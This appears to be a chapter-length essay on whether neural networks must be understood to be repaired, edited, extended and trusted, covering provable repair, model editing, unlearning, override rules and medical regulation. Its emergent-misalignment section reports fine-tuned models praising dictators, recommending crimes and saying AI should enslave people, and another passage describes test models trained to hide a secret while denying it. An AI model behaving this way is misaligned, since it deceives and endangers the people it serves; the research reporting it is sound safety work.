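Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on three networks. The first, SqueezeNet, classifies photographs. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs in nine classes but only 18.6% of a collection known to mislead such networks (it labelled a fox squirrel a sea lion with 99% confidence). The second reads handwritten digits and misread about 80% of them when fog was added to the images. The third is the ACAS Xu network in which Reluplex had found a counterexample to the rule about what may follow the advice "weak left".

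| Network | Weights | Guaranteed by the repair | Similar faults | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 727,626 | All 752 misleading photographs right | Not measured | Accuracy on ordinary photographs down 5.3 points |
| Digits | 88,010 | Every amount of fog right for 100 images | Accuracy on other foggy digits up 42.9 points | Accuracy on clear digits down 2.4 points |
| ACAS Xu | 13,350 | Rule obeyed everywhere on ten flat slices of the input space | 5,176 of 5,466 corrected | None of 5,466 broken |

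These figures are for the layer whose repair did the least damage, and each repair took less than 11 minutes. For the photographs, 7 of the 10 layers tried could be repaired. Linear programming proved that two others could not be, and the attempt on the remaining layer ran out of time.

After fine-tuning, the network also classified all 752 misleading photographs correctly, but its accuracy on ordinary ones fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. A more cautious version, which stopped early, didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the network then got at most 28% of the misleading ones right. Ordinary fine-tuning of the ACAS Xu network made it get 650 of the 5,466 cases wrong that it had previously got right.

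The comparison is closer for the foggy digits. With the better of two settings, fine-tuning on 100 images raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 60 points, a much larger gain than the guaranteed repair achieved, and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 3.2 points instead of 2.4. With the other setting, it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points, and in one run with 50 images the network ended up no better than chance. An engineer who tries several settings and tests the results may therefore get a better network from fine-tuning, but will have no guarantee about untested images.

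The guarantee covers only a tiny part of the input space, because an ACAS Xu network has five inputs and a flat slice has only two dimensions. After the repair, 290 of the other known violations remained, so the network still broke the rule. An authority would want a proof for the whole region where the rule applies. The engineers would have to verify the repaired network, add any new counterexample to the list and repair the network again, with no assurance that this process would ever end.

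"Smallest" also refers to the change in the weights, and a small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In SqueezeNet, the smallest possible repairs of early layers did much more damage than those of later layers. Liang and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to minimise the change in the weights or the loss of performance. Engineers care about performance, but performance is harder to express in a linear program because someone has to decide which inputs count.

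### Picking the neurons to change

Some later methods try to limit the damage by finding the neurons responsible for a fault. Liang and colleagues compare how neurons behave on inputs the network gets right and on those it gets wrong, then adjust the neurons that differ most. In tests on ACAS Xu networks, their method was much faster than earlier tools, but its guarantee is statistical because it relies on random samples.

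*DeepProv* (2025) shows how much the choice of neurons to repair can matter. It selects them by analysing how activity passes through a network. In one test, deliberate tampering with images of digits cut a network's accuracy to 13.1%. Changing selected neurons in the first layer raised this to 66.5% and lowered accuracy on untouched digits from 97.7% to 96.8%. Changing neurons in the next layer raised accuracy on the tampered images to only 36.3% and lowered accuracy on untouched digits by ten points. The earliest layer was the best place for a repair here, whereas in SqueezeNet the later layers were. The repairs also partly protected against kinds of tampering they were not designed for, which is some evidence that they fixed similar faults.

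*Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that automatically extracts rules from a network's activity, such as a pattern of active neurons that reliably accompanies one answer. A repair program called NNrepair uses these rules in place of the missing specification, adjusting the weights until inputs the network gets wrong produce the patterns that accompany correct answers. This works only to the extent that the network's existing behaviour is a good guide to what people want.

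*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) borrows a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, and searches for new weights without calculating slopes. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) follows Sotoudeh and Thakur more directly, since it also aims for a proof, in this case of fairness. Fairness suits this approach better than pedestrian detection does because people can state some versions of it exactly, such as the rule that changing an applicant's recorded sex must not change the decision.

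### Rewriting one fact in a language model

People can often spot a single factual error in a chatbot's output, such as the name of a minister who has left office, even though nobody can list all the correct outputs. Retraining a large model to fix one such error would be far too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the fact directly in the model's weights, which is called model editing.

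The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They added noise to the numbers representing the words "Space Needle" so that the model stopped answering "Seattle". Then they restored the original internal values at one point in the model at a time. Restoring the values in the middle layers, at the last word of the name, was most effective at bringing back the answer.

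ROME then treats one layer of weights in that area as a lookup table. The key is a list of numbers that represents the subject. The layer multiplies the key by its weights to produce the information stored about the subject. To edit a fact, ROME computes a new result for the subject's key and changes the weights so that the key produces it.

A layer with two weights shows why editing one fact may change others. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5, and the layer's input, or key, is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0.8) for the Louvre. The layer multiplies each number in the key by the matching weight and adds the results. Both landmarks give 1, which stands for "Paris", while −1 would stand for "Rome". The smallest change that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome lowers the first weight from 1 to −1. The Eiffel Tower then gives −1, but the Louvre gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. The Louvre also moves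 towards Rome because the two keys overlap in their first number.

A larger change avoids this. With weights of −1 and 2, the Eiffel Tower gives −1 and the Louvre gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, as before. ROME estimates which keys are common from a large body of text, and chooses the change that disturbs them least overall. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that leave the outputs for a chosen set of other keys almost exactly as they were. However, an edit to two weights can preserve only one other fact. In a real layer, where each key has thousands of numbers, an edit can preserve thousands of independent facts, but a language model stores far more than that.

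In its first tests, ROME came close to meeting all three conditions for a good repair. After an edit, GPT-2 XL always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt, and did so for about 96% of rewordings. On related subjects that should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability about 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Fine-tuning lowered that figure to about 40%.

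### Consequences and repeated edits

These tests covered rewordings of a fact but not what follows from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, within walking distance of the Colosseum. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested such consequences with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). The editing methods often failed to update related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results.

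Editing a fact in a language model is hard partly because the request is incomplete. It specifies the answer to one question, but the model has to answer every related question too. For example, a request to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not specify whether engineers moved it there last year or Gustave Eiffel built it there. The model should still connect the tower with the Paris exhibition of 1889 only if engineers moved it. In a database, a programmer would have one row to change and would know which other tables used it.

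The damage from edits also accumulates. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited models one fact after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and some of their general ability, then collapsed. Members of the group later traced the sudden collapses under ROME, an editing method, to an inconsistency in its code, so those collapses are not evidence that such editing must fail. The gradual loss is harder to dismiss as a coding error, because we would expect the overlapping keys to cause it.

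*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also cast doubt on the good results for single edits. It argued that the usual tests were too easy because they gave the model part of the correct answer while it was producing its own. When the model had to answer unaided, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. When edits were made one after another, the methods failed badly by the thousandth edit.

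An alternative is to fine-tune a model on many artificial documents that take the new fact for granted, such as news stories and encyclopedia entries. This changes many weights in ways that nobody tracks, but it is closer to how the model learned its other facts. *Believe It or Not* (October 2025) tests how well the technique works, and whether a model believes an implanted fact or merely repeats it. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the technique succeeds sometimes but not always. At the end of 2025 it was the least precise method but among the more promising ones, and it was still not reliable enough for an engineer who has to vouch for the result.

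### Finding a fact and knowing where to edit it

ROME's design assumes, as engineers do with most machines, that a repair should be made where the fault is. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They located many facts in a language model by the same method of adding noise and restoring values, then edited the facts at different layers. If the assumption were right, edits would have worked best in the layers where restoring the original values had the strongest effect, but they found almost no relation between the two. Edits far from the located site often worked just as well, and knowing which layer was edited was much more useful for predicting success than knowing where the fact seemed to be.

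Our earlier examples make this less surprising. In the six-weight network, we could correct the output at (1, 0) by changing either the weight going into the first neuron or the one coming out, though it wouldn't be useful to call either weight the location of the fault. In the altitude program, a programmer could likewise leave a faulty branch alone and correct its result in the code that calls the function. Programmers regard this as bad practice because anyone else who uses the function may still get the wrong result. An edit to a network that changes an answer but none of its consequences has the same flaw.

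The result counts against P3 in one way, because it shows that people can change a fact without editing the place where they found it. But it doesn't show that reading a network is useless for repair. Adding noise and restoring values shows where information passes through the model but very little about what each part does with it, and knowing only where information passes isn't enough to know how to fix the model.

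### Making a model forget

Developers sometimes want to remove something a model has learned, such as private data or knowledge that could help someone attack computer systems. In ordinary software, they could delete a file or a function. For networks, researchers have developed unlearning methods, which train a finished model further to remove specified knowledge while keeping the rest.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The usual test is a set of 1,987 four-option multiple-choice questions. An accuracy near 25%, the rate for blind guessing, suggests that a model has forgotten the subject, and some of the models scored about that.

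The researchers also dropped the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article about the work, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model that had lost the knowledge should do so on about a quarter of those questions, or somewhat more if the wording gives the answer away.

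The models' internals are consistent with this. Some unlearning methods seem to have trained the model to make errors whenever a text is about cybersecurity, and others to suppress an answer it has already computed, without deleting anything in either case.

This evidence comes from only one subject and a set of open models, and a commercial developer may have better methods. For the other nine models, a low score on both tests does not prove that the knowledge is gone, since a third way of asking might still reveal it. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled Microsoft study in which standard tests also overstated how much a model had forgotten.

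Hiding knowledge without removing it can be enough for some purposes. If the aim is to stop casual users from getting dangerous instructions, a model that does not give them is an improvement, even if its weights still contain the information. Hiding is not enough when a law requires a company to erase someone's data, or when anyone can download and modify the model's weights.

If an unlearning method works by reacting to the subject, the model will also give bad answers to a security engineer who asks an innocent question about that subject. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for damaging related concepts and sometimes general ability.

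Another approach is to plan for removal before training starts. In a method Anthropic published in 2026, developers give a model a separate module for each subject that could be misused, and train it so that what it learns about each subject goes into that subject's module. The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as thoroughly as never training on that material, without hurting the model's general performance.

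This is the clearest case of modifying a large network without reading it. Developers can remove the virology module without knowing what any of its weights do, as long as they know that it holds the network's knowledge of virology. Programmers can delete a file of someone else's code in the same way. But the developers have to decide in advance what they may want to remove. This approach would not have helped Pomerleau, who didn't know that his network would learn to steer by grass and so could not have set aside a module for it.

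### How much better reading would help

Anthropic has said that a network's failures are hard to diagnose and fix partly because people don't understand the network. Being able to read a network's internals may help more with diagnosing failures than with fixing them.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether an AI auditor could work out what was wrong with 58 models, each fine-tuned to behave oddly in some hidden way, for example by giving hints about a secret word while refusing to admit it. According to 凤凰网, the auditor was right 40% of the time when it could see only the models' outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also exaggerate whatever fine-tuning had changed in the model and watch the effect, and to 75% when it was also given descriptions of the neurons. Reading the neurons helped, but less than the cruder method of exaggerating the changes. The conditions were also favourable, because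 the researchers had a copy of each model from before the fault appeared, which an engineer would not have if the network had learned its fault in the original training.

Reading a network's internals can also guide its repair. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* describes a method that breaks a model's weights down into readable features and removes those that belong to a given concept. It reduced accuracy on the unwanted concept to as little as 7.7% and preserved related knowledge up to 31% better than earlier methods. This suggests that some of the side effects in other work were avoidable, and came from not knowing which parts of the model did what.

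Some of the difficulty of repair would remain even with perfect descriptions of neurons, because a network uses the same weights for many purposes, as with the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found. For 15 of the 18 facts they tried to remove, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons. When they did this to the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered with Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American author, rather than "I don't know." The edit produced this plausible wrong answer even though the researchers knew which neurons they were changing and what those neurons stood for.

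Understanding a network's weights also would not settle what the repaired network should do. Someone who understood every weight of the six-weight network would still have to ask the engineers whether it should output 0.5 or 0.4 for (0.5, 0). Someone would likewise have to decide what history a model should give for an Eiffel Tower in Rome. Ordinary programs raise such questions too, but a programmer encounters them while writing the correction, because the new line has to state which case it covers. A person who fine-tunes a network on corrected examples can finish without noticing these questions.

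P3 is false for modifying small control networks with exact requirements. A computer repaired an ACAS Xu network in 21 seconds without anyone having to read its weights. For large networks, P3 is partly true. Reading a network makes it easier to find the cause of a fault and to foresee some of what a change will disturb, but people have made useful changes without it, and people who could read the relevant parts have still caused damage. Pomerleau needed pictures of the weights to discover that his network was steering by the grass, but he repaired it by changing its training examples rather than editing the weights.

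## Adding new rules and new skills

A programmer can add a third sensor to the altitude program without changing the lines that compare the first two. Engineers can add a rule or skill to a neural network by writing ordinary code around it or by training it further, and neither requires reading the weights. The added code leaves the network itself unchanged, but further training may alter behaviour unrelated to the new skill.

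### Rules around a network

Katz defines an override rule as a condition on the network's inputs, a condition on its outputs, and a replacement action that the system takes if both conditions hold.

At each step, the network in the job scheduler DeepRM either picks a slot in a queue of waiting jobs or passes, starting no new job until a running one finishes. Under the developers' rule against scheduling jobs that don't exist, if a slot is empty (the input condition) and the network picks that slot (the output condition), the scheduler passes instead (the action).

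A rule could also settle a question from the previous section, where engineers wanted the six-weight network to give 0.8 instead of 1 for inputs of 1 and 0. If they want this because the cockpit display cannot show anything higher, they can add a rule that replaces any output above 0.8 with 0.8. This corrects both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and leaves the output for (0.5, 0) at 0.5. A reviewer can read the rule and trace it to the display requirement without knowing what any weight does. P3 is therefore false for this kind of extension.

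But a programmer can only write a rule about something that code can check. DeepRM's rule is easy to check because the network's input includes the state of the queue. Pomerleau would have needed a rule like "on a bridge, ignore the grass", but his system's input was 960 points of brightness. Code that recognised a bridge from those points would have been a second vision system with its own errors. Also, nobody would have thought to write the rule before the vehicle swerved. Katz expects engineers to discover some faults only after a network is in use, and other researchers found more undesirable behaviour in DeepRM after its release.

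### When rules pile up

DeepRM's rules are ordinary Python code in the module that runs the network. Katz warns that such rules put part of the system's logic where other developers might not look for it, and that as the rules multiply, it becomes unclear which one takes precedence when several apply.

Two sensible rules can also conflict and make a system unusable. Katz's example is a network with two inputs and two actions. One engineer adds a rule that the system must take action 2 whenever the first input is positive and larger than the second. Another engineer, worried that the network might always recommend action 2, adds a rule that the system must do something else after taking action 2 three times in a row. If the first input stays at 2 and the second at 1, the system takes action 2 three times. It then stops, because the first rule forbids action 1 and the second forbids action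 2.

Katz proposes writing each rule as a separate "scenario", a small program that can monitor the network's inputs and outputs and block some of its actions. A central program then takes the highest-scoring action that no scenario has blocked. If several rules apply, all their blocks count. This design also makes DeepRM behave slightly differently. Suppose the network gives an empty slot a score of 0.5, a real job 0.3 and passing 0.2. Katz's version blocks only the empty slot, so the job starts, whereas under the original rule the system passes and the job waits.

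Scenarios can still conflict, but since they interact only through the central program, a verifier can search for a sequence of inputs that leads to a deadlock, where no action is available. It can assume the network might choose any action, so it doesn't have to analyse the weights. Engineers can repeat the search whenever they add a rule. DeepRM's rule cannot cause a deadlock by itself, because it never blocks passing.

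Scenarios can also make a neural network try a different choice. Katz wrote one for Custard, a system that sets how fast a computer sends data over a network. If conditions and the chosen speed have stayed the same for ten rounds, the scenario blocks that speed once so that Custard can find out whether another works better. Katz did not measure how much the scenarios improved either system.

Katz thinks the network would still be needed even with many rules, because rules mostly forbid options and leave the network to rank the rest. This is also why a rule can stop DeepRM from choosing empty slots without making it better at choosing between two real jobs.

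### A table of the network's mistakes

If engineers know the right answer for every input, a computer can generate the rules. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu. One gives advice on which way an aircraft should turn, and the other on whether it should climb or descend. The correct advice comes from a large table covering a grid of situations, each defined by values such as distance and angle.

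The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table, then ran them on every situation in the grid. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the situation and the right advice in a second, smaller table called the safety net. In use, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if the situation isn't there. Each entry works as an override rule that applies to a single situation, so no two entries can conflict.

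| | Turning | Climbing and descending |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the grid | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A network that makes fewer errors needs a smaller safety net, but a larger network takes up more memory itself. Christensen and colleagues found the best balance at three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each. Larger networks did not reliably make fewer errors. The choice of network affects only the size of the system, because a big enough safety net corrects even a bad network's errors throughout the grid.

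The researchers compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB or more that a table for the real system would need, which is too much for current aircraft computers. This comparison is too generous to their method, because their simplified systems cover far fewer situations. The advice for one situation fits in one byte, so a plain list of the right advice for the whole grid would take about 2 MiB for turning and 35 MiB for climbing and descending, less than the safety-net versions take. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would shrink the larger system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list. It remains to be shown whether the method saves memory on the real systems, which have much larger grids.

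The guarantee covers only the grid, because a computer can check 36.5 million situations one by one but not the infinitely many between them. The turning system's grid has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, about 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. The system treats an aircraft at 13 degrees as if it were at 9 and gives the correct advice for 9, but the check doesn't show that this advice is also good for 13. The original table-based systems blended the values of neighbouring grid points instead of using just one. An earlier safety net, from 2021, used verifiers such as Reluplex to check whole boxes of situations, including those between grid points, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one moment in the encounter.

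Nobody has to read the networks, but somebody has to supply the table of right answers. For a pedestrian detector no such table exists.

### Forgetting an old skill

Engineers have to train a network further to teach it a skill that they cannot write as a rule or a table. The network may then lose skills it already had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A single neuron with two weights, and no ReLU to keep the arithmetic simple, is enough to show why. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the old skill is to give 1 for inputs of 1 and 1, which the neuron does. The new skill is to give 1 for inputs of 1 and 0, where it now gives 0.5. Training on the new example raises the first weight to 1. The second weight stays at 0.5 because its input is 0, so it has no effect on the error. The neuron now gives the right answer for the new example but gives 1.5 for the old one.

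The neuron could have kept both skills, since weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer in both cases, and training on the two examples together would have found those weights. Engineers therefore often mix old examples with the new ones, but they have to know which old skills to protect and still have examples of them. A company that fine-tunes someone else's language model usually has neither a list of the model's skills nor the text it learned them from.

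D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described a broader problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which they summarized as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model combines its inputs, so adding one can change how it uses all the others. Suppose a model estimates altitude from one altimeter, with a weight of 1. Engineers add a second altimeter of the same quality and retrain the model. Each altimeter now has a weight of about 0.5, because averaging two readings cancels some of the random error. If the first altimeter then reads 100 metres too high, the estimate is off by about 50 metres instead of 100. The estimate has improved, but the engineers need to recheck any warning code that relied on the old size of the error, even though they didn't mean to change how the model used the first altimeter.

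Freezing the old weights doesn't solve the problem. Engineers often fine-tune language models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Removing the added weights restores the original model, but while they are in place, they can affect the answer to any question.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured the effect on their other skills. On tests of science, arithmetic and following instructions, two models lost an average of 6.7 and 5.9 percentage points, and the other six changed by less than 2. All eight gave coherent answers less often, with drops of 0.1 to 26.5 points. Most of the training examples contained deliberately bad answers, so the figures may not apply to a model that is learning something useful.

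### From insecure code to praise for dictators

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code that the requests had not asked for. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming: it praised dictators, recommended crimes and said that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

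*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the experiment's two controls, neither of which showed the effect. One set of models was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The code in the teaching examples was nearly the same as the code that produced the effect, so the code alone cannot explain the change. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

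Other bad examples have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the version trained on wrong car-maintenance answers for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers, which a person checking the training data is more likely to miss, did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones.

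In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with under 0.5% after training on good advice.

Models differ greatly in how far the damage spreads. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model always misbehaves. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The average was close to zero for models trained on good answers to the same prompts. Larger models were not clearly safer. The two newest models did best, but the researchers suspect LoRA had less influence on Qwen3.8-27B because it reaches a smaller part of that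 model's unusual design.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The best-supported explanation as of 2026 is that fine-tuning on harmful advice strengthens a model's representation of a harmful character. A language model first learns from a huge body of text to continue the words of every kind of speaker, including villains, swindlers and sarcastic reviewers. Its internal activity represents some of these types of speaker as directions. Strengthening the direction for a harmful character lowers the error on all the harmful fine-tuning examples at once. The same direction also influences answers about money or politics, so those change too. This would also explain the teaching control, since a helpful teacher would supply insecure code for a security class.

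Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning. Of 2.1 million features, they named the one that most strongly controlled the misalignment "toxic persona". It was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the ordinary model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed such answers. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. Strengthening one of these features in a well-behaved model made 62% of its answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning had, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

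Nadaf went further by identifying the relevant directions before any fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process identical responses under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how its activity differed. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing these directions from its activity throughout training reduced that to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent any bad character. When he fine-tuned the model on insecure code, the teaching version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the ordinary one, contrary to the original experiment.

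*Follow the Gradient* mentions another explanation, that a generally harmful model is a more stable solution with a lower error than one that is harmful in a single subject. The two explanations are compatible, because a ready-made direction for harmful characters would be one reason the general solution is easier to reach. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some evidence of shared machinery, reporting that three of the five attention components ranked most important were the same in every fine-tuned model. Domingues and colleagues still call the cause contested, because researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods.

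### Updating a single fact

Few developers would train a model on bad medical advice, but many need to update a model's facts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that training on false but harmless statements can also cause misalignment. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the errors in the training data became more severe.

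They then trained the model on one false fact at a time, using 12 recent events for which it had strongly favoured the true outcome. For each event they generated two sets of examples. For one set, they told the writer to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the writer a story about a world in which the false outcome had happened. They removed these instructions before training.

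All the trained models output the false outcome as fact. The researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to test whether the models still represented the true outcome as true. The more strongly the probe still favoured the true outcome, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation across the 12 facts was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The examples based on a story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

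A true update can contradict what a model learned earlier just as a false statement does, which is a worry for someone approving updates. If a minister has left office, for example, the model may still rate the old name as correct after fine-tuning on the new one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test this case, because all the outcomes that caused trouble in their experiments were false.

### What an approver can check

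Fine-tuning changes numbers throughout the network or adds a set of new weights, and an approver can't read either one the way they could read changed lines of code. The approver could instead examine the training data or test the new model.

Examining the data catches only obvious problems. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried two safety filters, which both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. But in any of the false-fact sets, one filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples and the other at most 1.2%. A method that uses the model's internal activity detected that the statements were false but could not predict which set would cause more misalignment.

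Testing depends on asking the right questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, on average, to the eight questions that most studies use, yet discriminated more in a separate test. Rare failures are even harder to find. If an update makes a model give harmful answers to one question in 10,000, testers who ask 3,000 random questions have a 74% chance of seeing none, and they have to repeat the test after the next update.

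Reading part of the network can help here. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though ordinary tests still detected no misaligned answers. This gives some support to P3, but the method works only for a kind of failure that researchers already know how to recognise.

Undoing the damage looks easier. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate in their insecure-code model to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. But Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that after some remedies, a model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its earlier training.

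### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical regulators have had to deal with updates because manufacturers want to keep retraining their devices on new data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. They add that the guidance covers which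 changes still need a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the network every year on images from new models of scanner. Before releasing a new version, the company would have to test it on 5,000 scans kept out of training. The new version would have to find at least as many bleeds as the old one on every model of scanner, without raising more false alarms. If retraining had improved its results on new scanners but worsened them on old ones, this test should reveal it. Training the software to find tumours would be a new use, so the company would probably have to apply again.

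Nobody has to read the weights to approve an update of this kind, so P3 is false for such updates. The arrangement works because the software only looks for bleeds. It can miss one or report one that isn't there, but it can't give a doctor harmful advice on other subjects. But the plan protects only against side effects that somebody thought to test for. If the new version got worse at reading scans of patients with metal implants, and the 5,000 scans included only two such patients, it would probably pass.

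Other countries may adopt similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt them.

A plan for a medical chatbot would be much harder to write, because an update meant to improve its advice on drug doses could change what it tells a suicidal patient. The manufacturer would have to list in advance the conversations in which the chatbot's answers must not get worse. In August, FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images, and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring could catch some of an update's side effects that the plan did not cover, but only after patients had been exposed to them.

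## Whether a system must be understood to be trusted

A regulator that lets a company retrain its brain-scan software every year, as long as each new version passes an agreed test, accepts the software without knowing what its weights do. If that is reasonable, opacity may matter less than the argument about it implies. The conclusion of that argument was that it becomes harder to certify, modify, extend and reason about networks, or that doing so requires other methods. Someone who wants to use a network can accept every premise and reply that testing is one of those methods and is good enough.

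### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London defends this reply with examples from medicine in which evidence that a drug helps came before an understanding of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. For decades they have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

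Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene to prevent it, but more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "simply a lethal prejudice" where doctors know so little about causes.

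He does not want hospitals to trust every accurate network. He thinks regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. Developers, in his view, should test each system on data from several places and then compare it with ordinary care in a trial.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Aviation is more like bridge-building, so an aviation authority that gives up explanations loses something doctors often never had. But this depends on the task. Nobody has a theory of what runway debris looks like, so an engineer who builds a debris detector is in much the same position as a doctor with a drug that seems to work.

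*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that a drug such as aspirin keeps the same mechanism, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Developers can prevent such changes by freezing the network, as the draft aviation standard requires, but the conditions in which it operates can still change.

### Trusting a process because it usually works

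Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the medical argument into a general account of when people may believe a computer's results, which they call computational reliabilism. Under it, a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process.

Suppose a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence that it is reliable, none of which requires anyone to read its weights. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, and check that the results do not depend on some arbitrary detail of the model. They can also look at the record of successes and failures with similar systems, and ask medical experts to judge the program.

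Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would help much. If a second program draws a heatmap to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heatmap shows what the first program did, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to explanations that people accept because they look convincing, but it is weaker against explanations that people can test. For example, researchers check whether a language model's description of a neuron predicts the neuron's activity on new text, without needing to understand how the model came up with the description.

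People who believe the same result can still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in premature babies. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can believe the algorithm and say that they put safety first.

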